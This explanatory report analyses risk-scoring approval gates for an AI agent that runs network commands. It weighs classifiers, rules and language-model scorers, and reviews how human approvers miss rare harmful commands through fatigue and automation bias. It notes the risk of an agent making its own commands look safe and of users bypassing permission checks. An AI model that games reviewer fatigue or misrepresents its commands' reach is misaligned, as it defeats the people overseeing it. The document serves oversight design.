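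Matrices do have advantages. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which covers methods for the European Food Safety Authority, says they are simple and make an assessment easier to follow, but calls for clear and preferably numerical definitions of each level. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* similarly accepts matrices tailored to a particular problem if assessors apply them consistently and openly. These points matter less here than where people rate a few hazards by hand, because software can multiply four numbers 2,000 times a day as easily as it can look up a colour in a matrix.

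Expected loss can also give a false impression of precision, so Krisper recommends ranges instead of single values. If the probability for the 40-zone policy could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, its score is between $1,600 and $32,000. If the approval threshold falls outside that range, the decision is the same whichever probability is right. If it falls inside, holding the command for approval is the cautious choice.

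### Rules, trained models and language models

Software can estimate the probability of harm from fixed rules, a model trained on past incidents, or a language model.

A rule assigns a value to each type of command. It is fast, and anyone can check why a command got its score. Rules are also common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval features in agent products and research. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and several plugins ask for approval when a command matches a fixed list of dangerous patterns. The coding tool Cursor and some others estimate risk and ask only above a threshold. The weakness of rules is that somebody has to anticipate each dangerous combination of command, place and time.

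A trained model can find such combinations in the records. At ING, Kapel and colleagues compared three models with the bank's rule-based score, and the best model outperformed it. Descriptions of the change and data about the team making it were among the strongest predictors. The team data may not help much with an AI agent, because the agent makes every change itself.

RBC had relied on questionnaires filled in by the person requesting the change, which caught about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. Arulpragasam and colleagues' model caught 63%. It combines many small decision trees and uses 28 features, including the number of dependent applications. It also shows approvers how much each feature contributed to a result.

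The improvement is large, but the test included only 35 harmful changes. The model caught 22 of them, so the true catch rate for changes like these could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 77%. Harmful changes also made up 17% of the test set, many times their share in real life. The model wrongly flagged 18 of the 168 low-risk changes, or 11%. At that rate, the example network would have more than 200 false alarms a day, but only 45 reviews left after the fixed rules. The real rate might be lower, because some of the low-risk changes in the data had caused minor incidents and were probably hard to tell apart from the harmful ones. The operator could also reduce false alarms by setting a stricter cut-off, but the model would then miss more harmful commands.

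An operator would need to adjust RBC's model before using its output in the expected-loss formula. The model predicts major incidents, and a change with wide reach is more likely to cause one, so multiplying the model's output by the number of users would count reach twice. The operator should train the model to predict failures of any size and should estimate the size separately. Meta's Diff Risk Score, which rates code changes by how likely they are to cause a serious incident, would need the same adjustment.

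Language models can process a written plan and may detect a danger that no rule or past incident covers. Arulpragasam and colleagues rejected them as scorers because the same request can get different scores between runs, and auditors cannot trace how the model reached a score. Their system instead uses the plan's text to find the 100 most similar past changes, gives more weight to closer matches and more serious incidents, and passes a single number to the trained model.

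Shang and colleagues had a panel of five language models judge whether agents' actions were safe. The majority agreed with human labels in 66 of 84 cases, or 79%. When all five models agreed with each other, they matched the human labels 97% of the time. The models were given a description of the risk in each scenario, which a live gate would not have. Still, a split panel seems a good reason to hold a command. An operator could set the basic probability with rules or a trained model and let a language model raise it but not lower it. An attacker who tricked the language model could then cause false alarms but could not get a dangerous command through.

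### Why the agent should not score its own commands

The agent that proposes a command should not supply the number of users the command affects. Letting it do so would repeat the problem with RBC's questionnaires, which rewarded people who knew how to make a change look safe. The agent could also get the number wrong by mistake, because it may miss that zones 18 and 19 depend on zone 17, or that another system copies the file it is editing.

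Shang and colleagues' results suggest that agents also adjust poorly to scale. In scenarios with no safe way to complete the task, the models acted unsafely 57% of the time when the researchers varied how many people or things an action affected, compared with 38% when they varied how harmful its direct output was. This is only indirect evidence, because the two sets of scenarios were not identical and nobody asked the agents to count users.

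The gate should work out reach in two steps. First, it does a dry run, which lists the routers and settings the command would change without changing them. It then looks these up in an inventory that records which zones and users depend on each router and where the system copies each setting. If a router is missing from the inventory, the gate should treat the reach as unknown and hold the command. A dry run will not reveal every fault, but it can show that a command addressed to one zone would alter a file that all 40 zones load.

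Reach also has to include what the agent can do through other agents. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could read logs, post messages and draft documents. In November 2025 the company upgraded the agent's underlying model and changed nothing else. The agent then found the cause of an incident while no human was present, and asked a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions without relying on what they believe the current model can do. By the same reasoning, the inventory used for scoring should list every system the agent can reach, directly or through other agents, even if it has never used them.

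The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a risk score because it leaves out the size of the harm. Suppose the agent reports 99.9% confidence that the 40-zone routing policy will work and 80% confidence that restarting an access point will. Even if both percentages are accurate, the expected loss is $1,600 for the routing policy and $2 for the restart. A gate that held commands below 90% confidence would stop the restart and let the routing policy run. The percentages may well be inaccurate, too, and high confidence that the policy will relieve the congestion may not account for what else the change could break.

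In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) sends an action to a person if confidence is low, the action is irreversible or its cost exceeds a limit, so high confidence alone is not enough to skip review. In the expected-loss formula, low confidence can reasonably raise the probability of harm, but high confidence should not reduce it below the rate of harm in the operator's records.

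## How well people review approval requests

The earlier example assumed that the administrator catches 75% of the harmful commands the gate holds. When Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous commands from its coding agent, they caught 13.6%. At that rate, the operator in the example would stop 11% of all harmful commands instead of 60%.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one,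 and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic's classifier, an automatic check that blocks commands it rates as dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from the published counts:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
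| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using the testers as well as the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers' refusal rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session.

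Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result when it announced that the classifier would become the default, so it had an interest in finding a wide gap. The post also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the testers or the classifier wrongly stopped during the test, a serious omission because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but gives no matching figure for people.

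Because the testers were not working on their own projects, they had little to lose if a command wrecked the test environment, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing in it mattered. But they knew that the vendor was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline within sessions is weaker evidence than the overall rate, because the post does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts before the dangerous one may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

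Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks, and a language model graded the harm.

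The company uses these results to argue for replacing most individual approvals with the classifier. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would surely include a routing change for 200,000 users.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people are clicking through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't prove it. If h is the share of requests that deserve refusal, c is the catch rate and f is the share of safe requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses, then:

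approval rate = 1 − [h × c + (1 − h) × f]

A perfect reviewer (c = 100%, f = 0) approves 97% of requests if 3% of them deserve refusal. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%. The table shows three reviewers who each approve 970 requests out of 1,000:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Safe ones refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
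| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Careful but overcautious | 5 | 4 | 26 | 80% |

To tell which of these reviewers it employs, an operator needs to know which requests were harmful as well as which were approved.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do. Users clearly don't approve everything the agent proposes. However, they may reject a plan because it misses a feature or uses the wrong method, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. The difference is still a reason to try showing an administrator one plan for a change to 40 zones instead of 40 separate requests.

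Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Some of those users may have been working in an isolated environment where this was safe. The equivalent on the example network would be an administrator who is tired of the prompts and grants standing approval for all routing changes.

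### Four explanations for missed commands

Habituation means people respond less to a prompt because they have seen it many times. Declining vigilance means their attention drifts during a long stretch of work, regardless of what is on the screen. Reviewers who think problems are unlikely demand stronger evidence before refusing a request. Reviewers who trust the machine assume that the agent, or the software around it, has already got things right.

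The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits all four explanations. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has seen the same box 50 times, worked for a while, found nothing wrong and watched the agent behave well. Operators would still want to know which explanation matters most, because the remedies differ. Shorter shifts might restore attention, but they would not stop an administrator from trusting the agent too much.

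### Rare problems

Research on low expectations comes mostly from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

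Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the same effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the normal screening queue of an urban hospital. Half showed cancer, which raised the share of cancers in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists, who each saw about eight of the test cases, missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

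Psychologists distinguish two ways in which performance could change. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, written c (no relation to the catch rate above), is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H, which corresponds to the catch rate, and the false-positive rate F, the share of harmless cases that the person wrongly reports:

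d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the laboratory, the radiologists' hit rate was 88% and their false-positive rate was 27%, which gives d′ = 1.79 and c = −0.28. In the clinic, the rates were 70% and 20%, which gives d′ = 1.37 and c = 0.16. The higher c means they were more reluctant to report anything in the clinic, whether or not cancer was present. Their sensitivity, d′, also seems to have dropped, but with only 50 cancers that could be chance.

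*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

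If the same applies to administrators, some will notice a problem with a command and approve it anyway because most such problems turn out to be harmless. This habit is expensive when commands affect many users or zones. At a 2% chance of failure, the routing policy for all 40 zones has an expected loss of $32,000, so an administrator who thinks failure is that likely should refuse the command unless going without the change would cost more. However, 49 out of 50 such refusals would block a command that would have done no harm.

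Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Administrators get this feedback when a command they approved runs smoothly, but a refused command never runs, so they may never find out whether refusing it prevented an outage.

Reviewers' chance of catching a fault depends on how common that particular fault is, as well as how common faults are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, an administrator who regularly catches wrong router addresses could easily miss a fault in emergency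 call routing that comes up once a year.

Researchers have had trouble reducing people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews an earlier series of seven experiments in which neither slowing people down nor having two people search together improved detection of rare targets. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also produced more false positives. The failure of paired searching suggests that operators may not catch more rare harmful requests by adding a second approver, although two people who decide separately might do better than two who search together.

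Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses of rare targets were hasty responses, which people caught if they could correct them. An approval gate could likewise give administrators a minute to take back an approval before the command runs. This would help administrators who clicked too fast but not those who misunderstood the command.

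### Wandering attention

Classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, so a person who looked away missed them. An approval request stays on the screen until the administrator decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical scans, which remain visible until the radiologist moves on.

People can miss rare targets because their minds wander, even when the target stays in view. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), volunteers searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, each of which stayed visible until they answered. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, volunteers reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, which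 covered 60 people, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

This seems to conflict with the evidence for a shift in the criterion, but both findings could be right. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and the criterion shifts less without it, so the effect of mind wandering may have been easier to detect. Participants also had to report their own lapses, which they may not always have noticed. The experiment gives operators a reason to break up long runs of harmless requests, though searching for coloured letters is far duller than reading network changes.

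### Repeated warnings

Hospitals have years of records on how people respond to repeated alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The clinicians' software issued almost 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

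In an observational study, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they averaged per visit. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. Acceptance showed no clear link to the number of patients or visits. Because the study was observational, it can't prove that the reminders caused the drop, but the results suggest that an operator should look at how many approval requests repeat earlier ones, as well as the total.

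Acceptance fell in the months after introduction for only one of six new reminders, which suggests that habituation was not the main cause. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation probably occurs with some alerts and not others.

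High override rates, like high approval rates, are a poor measure of fatigue because some of the decisions are correct. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that clinicians at two academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. Removing bad alerts lowers override rates somewhat. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital retired irrelevant alerts.

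The evidence on computer security warnings is more limited than people often assume. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* repeats an estimate that people click through more than 90% of browser warnings about website security certificates without reading them. But many of these warnings come from badly configured websites rather than attacks, so clicking through is often harmless. Anthropic's test is more informative about repeated security prompts because every tester saw a prompt that clearly should have been refused.

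### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine does or recommends even when there is reason to doubt it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Drivers have only seconds to react, so administrators who have several minutes to read a request may well do better.

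An agent's written argument for its command can lead administrators to trust the command too much, a risk that drivers don't face. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its classifier checks an action, so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. When the company left those messages in, along with the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on human reviewers. An operator could try showing administrators the affected zones and users first, and the agent's reasons only after they have formed a view.

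### How a Citigroup trader approved a $196 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business sent an order more than 3,000 times too large, despite having two chances to cancel it. UK regulators the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the business a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened.

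The trader meant to sell $58 million worth of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked the total in one field on the screen. A price feed was down, so the software had multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of the real price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

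At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can. The warning about the order's total value showed no amount because price data was missing. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, for confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK".

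All this took at most 40 seconds, since the order was already running at 08:56:40. Later controls stopped much of the order, but Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled it at 09:10. The bank lost $48 million.

The notices don't give the number of such pop-ups the trader normally saw, so it is unclear how much fatigue contributed to the mistake. The trader was also checking their own order, whereas an administrator at an approval gate reviews a command an agent wrote and may spot an error more easily. But the trader was a professional with real money at stake, and the second pop-up was short and displayed the correct total, so longer or more numerous warnings would not have prevented the mistake.

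The FCA's main criticism was that London had no hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 that block cancelled any order above $4 billion. A similar limit in London would have cancelled the entire order before anyone could approve it. The example operator could add such a limit to its never list, for instance by barring any single command that restarts every router in all 40 zones at once.

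The design of the pop-up probably mattered too, because it put hundreds of warnings about individual shares ahead of the one fact that could have exposed the mistake, the size of the whole order. An approval request for the 40-zone routing policy should open with "200,000 users in 40 zones" rather than make the administrator add up 40 separate warnings.

### What applies to administrators

The effect of rarity probably carries over to approval requests. It appears in many kinds of search, and expertise did not reliably protect against it in the experiments. However, nearly all of this research used images, whereas an administrator reads a description of a change and works out its consequences. Nobody has shown that the effect is the same size for that kind of task.

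The exact 13.6% catch rate is much less likely to apply to administrators. An administrator knows more than a hired tester, bears more responsibility for the result and, with 30 requests a day, has more time for each one. But Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the policy change behind Google's June 2025 outage might have looked routine to almost anyone. An administrator could be far more careful than the testers and still miss most faults like that.

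The point at which administrators tire is also unknown. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts in a session, but 50 requests is not necessarily a safe daily limit for someone reviewing network changes. An operator would have to measure how many requests its own reviewers can handle, and any simulation of reviewer fatigue would need the same measurement.

An operator can predict how its threshold changes the administrators' task. Suppose two of the agent's 2,000 daily commands are harmful. If the gate holds 60 commands a day for approval, including 1.6 harmful ones on average, administrators should refuse 2.7% of requests. If the operator lowers the threshold so that the gate holds 400, including 1.9 harmful ones on average, that share falls below 0.5%. The administrators would have nearly seven times as many requests to read, and harmful commands would be much rarer among them. Both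 changes could lower their catch rate.

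## Choosing the threshold

A review is worth doing if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs its drawbacks. How much harm it prevents depends on the reviewer as well as the command, so an operator needs to estimate how often its administrators catch harmful commands before choosing a threshold.

### The break-even score

Let p be the probability that a command does harm, L the loss if it does, d the catch rate and c the cost of a review. Running the command without review has an expected loss of p × L. With a review, the operator pays c and the administrator prevents a share d of the loss, so the expected cost is:

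c + p × L × (1 − d)

Review is the cheaper choice if this comes to less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × L × d > c

Dividing by d gives p × L > c/d. Since p × L is the expected loss, which is also the risk score, the break-even threshold is c/d. A review costs $40 on the example network. If administrators catch 80% of harmful commands, the threshold is $50. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is about $294. The two thresholds treat the four scored commands as follows:

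| Command | Loss if it fails | Risk score | $50 threshold | $294 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an access point | $10 | $0.01 | Run | Run |
| Add a firewall rule in one zone | $5,000 | $25 | Run | Run |
| Change the routing policy in one zone | $40,000 | $200 | Hold | Run |
| Change the routing policy in all 40 zones | $1.6 million | $8,000 | Hold | Hold |

If administrators never missed a fault, the threshold would be the cost of a review as a fraction of the loss it would prevent. Weather forecasters have long used this rule, called the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies taking precautions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to sending an AI system's answers for human review. An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

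A single dollar threshold corresponds to very different probabilities of failure, so one probability threshold cannot suit commands with different reach. At $50, the gate should hold the one-zone routing policy if it fails more than once in 800 runs, and the 40-zone version if it fails more than once in 32,000. It should never hold the access point restart, because even a certain failure would cost less than the review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that one confidence threshold cannot suit fields whose errors have different consequences.

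Averages are misleading for a similar reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's actions people should review, based on the average harm from an unreviewed action. If a is the share that runs without review, c the review cost and h the average harm, the cost per action is:

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

The β term represents errors that spread because later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones. If β is zero, it is cheapest to review everything when the average harm, h, exceeds the review cost, c, and nothing when it doesn't. With some spreading, an agent whose average harm is about a third of the review cost should have about a fifth of its actions reviewed. But if commands on the example network had an average expected loss of $5, the formula would result in no reviews unless β exceeded 3.5. Even the 40-zone policy, with an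 expected loss of $8,000, would run without review. The formula may help a company decide how closely to supervise a new agent, but setting a threshold requires a score for each command.

### The cost of refusing safe commands

An administrator can also refuse a command that was safe, which leaves the network congested for no reason. If f is the share of safe requests that administrators wrongly refuse and w is the cost of each wrongful refusal, review pays when:

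p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × w

For small values of p, the threshold is roughly (c + f × w)/d. Suppose administrators refuse 5% of safe commands and each refusal costs users $400 in slow service. With a catch rate of 80%, the threshold rises from $50 to $75. If each refusal cost $4,000, the threshold would be $300, and the one-zone routing policy should run without review.

A careless reviewer who refuses requests at random will refuse harmful and safe commands equally often, so their catch rate, d, equals f. With d = f in the formula, their reviews can be worth the $40 only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × w. In that case, the operator would do better to refuse the command outright and save the $40.

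Reviewers can also add errors, for instance by editing a command badly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* accounts for this with a residual error rate, r, for reviewed items. Review is then worthwhile only if p exceeds r + c/L. For the one-zone routing policy, c/L is 0.1%. If 0.5% of reviewed commands still contained a fault, whatever their original risk, review would be worthwhile only for commands with more than a 0.6% chance of failure. The routing policy has a 0.5% chance of failure, so sending it to an administrator would do slightly more harm than good.

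All these formulas need accurate scores as well as a good ranking. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They weighted missing a warm day as heavily as 100 expert reviews, and wrongly predicting one as heavily as three. If the expert is always right, a prediction of cool water is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of warm water when that chance is above 33%.

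Yu and colleagues then tested a more elaborate model for estimating those chances. It ranked the program's errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did, but using it cost more, the equivalent of 0.57 reviews a day instead of 0.42. The model had too little data to estimate risks near 1% well, and it sent 44% of days to the expert instead of 31%. A command scorer could easily have the same problem, because most commands on a well-run network have a failure rate below 1%. The operator therefore has to check the scorer's estimates against incident records before relying on a threshold in dollars.

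### Weak reviewers and dangerous commands

Taken literally, the break-even rule has an alarming result: the worse the administrators are, the more commands run without review.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares only two options, running a command with a review and running it without one. The operator can also refuse the command or narrow it to fewer zones. For the 40-zone routing policy, ignoring wrongful refusals by the reviewer, the options are:

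| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Run without review | $8,000 |
| Review with a 13.6% catch rate | $6,952 |
| Review with an 80% catch rate | $1,640 |
| Run in one zone only | $200, plus the cost of delaying the other 39 |
| Refuse | The cost of going without the change |

A review by someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers reduces the expected cost by only 13%. If refusing the change would cost $1,000 in slow service while the agent looks for another solution, refusal is better than either kind of review. Limiting the change to one zone may be even better. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to let the agent do less, and never evidence that a command is safe to run.

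An operator can also check whether its reviewers improve on the model's accuracy. Yu and colleagues show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. On one set of river predictions, the model was right about 93% of the time, and experts with simulated accuracies below roughly that level made the results worse.

### More risky commands than reviews

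The example network's 60 careful reviews a day cover 3% of its commands, and the fixed rules leave only 45 of those reviews for scored commands. Suppose 120 scored commands a day exceed the $50 threshold.

The administrators should start with the 45 highest scores. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, with room for k reviews, the cheapest policy is to review the k cases with the largest expected saving. If the review cost and the catch rate are the same for every command, those are the commands with the highest scores. The working threshold is then the 45th-highest score, say $200. When reviewers are in short supply, the operator needs only to rank the commands correctly, not to assign them accurate dollar values.

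But 75 commands are left over, and each is worth reviewing. If the expected loss averages $90 per command, letting them all run without review has an expected loss of $6,750 a day. Reviewing them carefully would cost $3,000 and reduce the expected loss to $1,350, saving $2,400 a day. That would take two and a half more administrators, each doing 30 reviews a day, so the operator should hire them if this many commands are left over every day.

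Until then, it has to reduce the demand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, rather than let the surplus commands run without approval. On the example network, the agent could also narrow some of the 75 commands until they score below $50, or combine related ones into one plan for an administrator to read.

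Suppose the top 45 of the 120 commands have an average expected loss of $400 each, or $18,000 in total. If the two administrators review only those at an 80% catch rate, they prevent $14,400 of expected loss at a cost of $1,800, for a net benefit of $12,600. Reviewing all 120 would cost $4,800 and cover $24,750 of expected loss. To do better than with the shorter list, they would need a catch rate above 70% while reading well over twice as many requests as they can handle carefully. Any drop in the catch rate would also affect the 15 commands from the fixed rules, which include the most dangerous ones on the network.

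*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about code. If a fixed number of reviewers check every case, each case gets less scrutiny. The paper recommends choosing the threshold and the size of the review queue together, but acknowledges that it did not measure reviewers' time or the defects they missed. The 70% figure shows what an operator would need to measure to settle the question for its own staff.

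Administrators may raise the threshold themselves if the operator does not. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to model people who check an AI system's drafts. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers' time becomes more expensive as the queue grows. The model's rule is to check a draft only if:

probability of error > cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from an error)

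This is in effect the break-even rule with a burden of review that changes through the day. In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common and changed nothing else. The longer reviews added to congestion, and the probability at which a draft was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%. For a given level of risk, reviewers also spent less time on the drafts they did check. This is a calculation about perfectly rational reviewers, not an observation of real ones, but it means an operator can't blame every skipped check on laziness. If administrators start approving commands unread that they would have read last week, the agent may be sending too many.

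### Setting the threshold before the day begins

Commands arrive one at a time, so the gate cannot identify the day's 45 highest scores until the day ends. If a command scores $210 at nine in the morning, the gate cannot yet determine whether it will be in the top 45.

The simplest solution is to set the threshold from recent weeks' scores and leave some review capacity spare. If an average of 45 scored commands a day exceed the threshold and they arrive independently, the administrators will receive more than 45 on nearly half of all days. With an average of 35, that happens on about 4% of days. Real commands don't arrive independently, because a fault in one zone can prompt the agent to issue dozens of related ones within an hour. The operator therefore also needs a rule for days when more commands exceed the threshold than the administrators can review.

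It should also set capacity for each shift. If administrators get 60 requests on Monday and none on Tuesday, they are overloaded on Monday even though they could comfortably handle the daily average of 30.

### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

In the calculations so far, the catch rate stays fixed until administrators exceed their capacity. Turan's preprint *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) simulates a reviewer whose reliability falls gradually with each additional request.

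Turan, an independent researcher, wrote and labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Many were deliberately difficult: 54 were ambiguous, 23 disguised something harmful, and 12 looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder that the computer can easily rebuild. By Turan's labels, 42 actions were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. A language model, helped by fixed rules for the clear cases, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The costs of each decision were:

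| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs | Cost if a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, the lowest-cost policy was to send almost everything to a person. This was largely a result of the numbers chosen. For an action that is either safe or should be blocked, review is worthwhile if the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%, and a quarter of the actions in the set should have been blocked. The scorer was also poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones. To catch every dangerous action, it had to hold nearly every safe one. A stronger language model did only slightly better.

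Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on what is risky by having a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-abiding reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human administrators could agree more or less than these simulated reviewers. But if two administrators disagree about which commands are harmful, the catch rate will depend on whose answers the operator counts as correct. Defining harm as a loss in dollars should help, because the administrators can then debate a specific estimate.

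For the main simulation, Turan assumed that the chance of a correct decision on request number ℓ is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th. Turan varied the threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the gate let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

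| Capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Lowering the threshold at first reduces the danger, because actions that would have run unchecked now go to a reviewer who is still fairly fresh. Lowering it further increases the danger, because the extra requests are increasingly safe ones that arrive throughout the day, so the reviewer has handled more requests and is more tired by the time they reach the dangerous ones.

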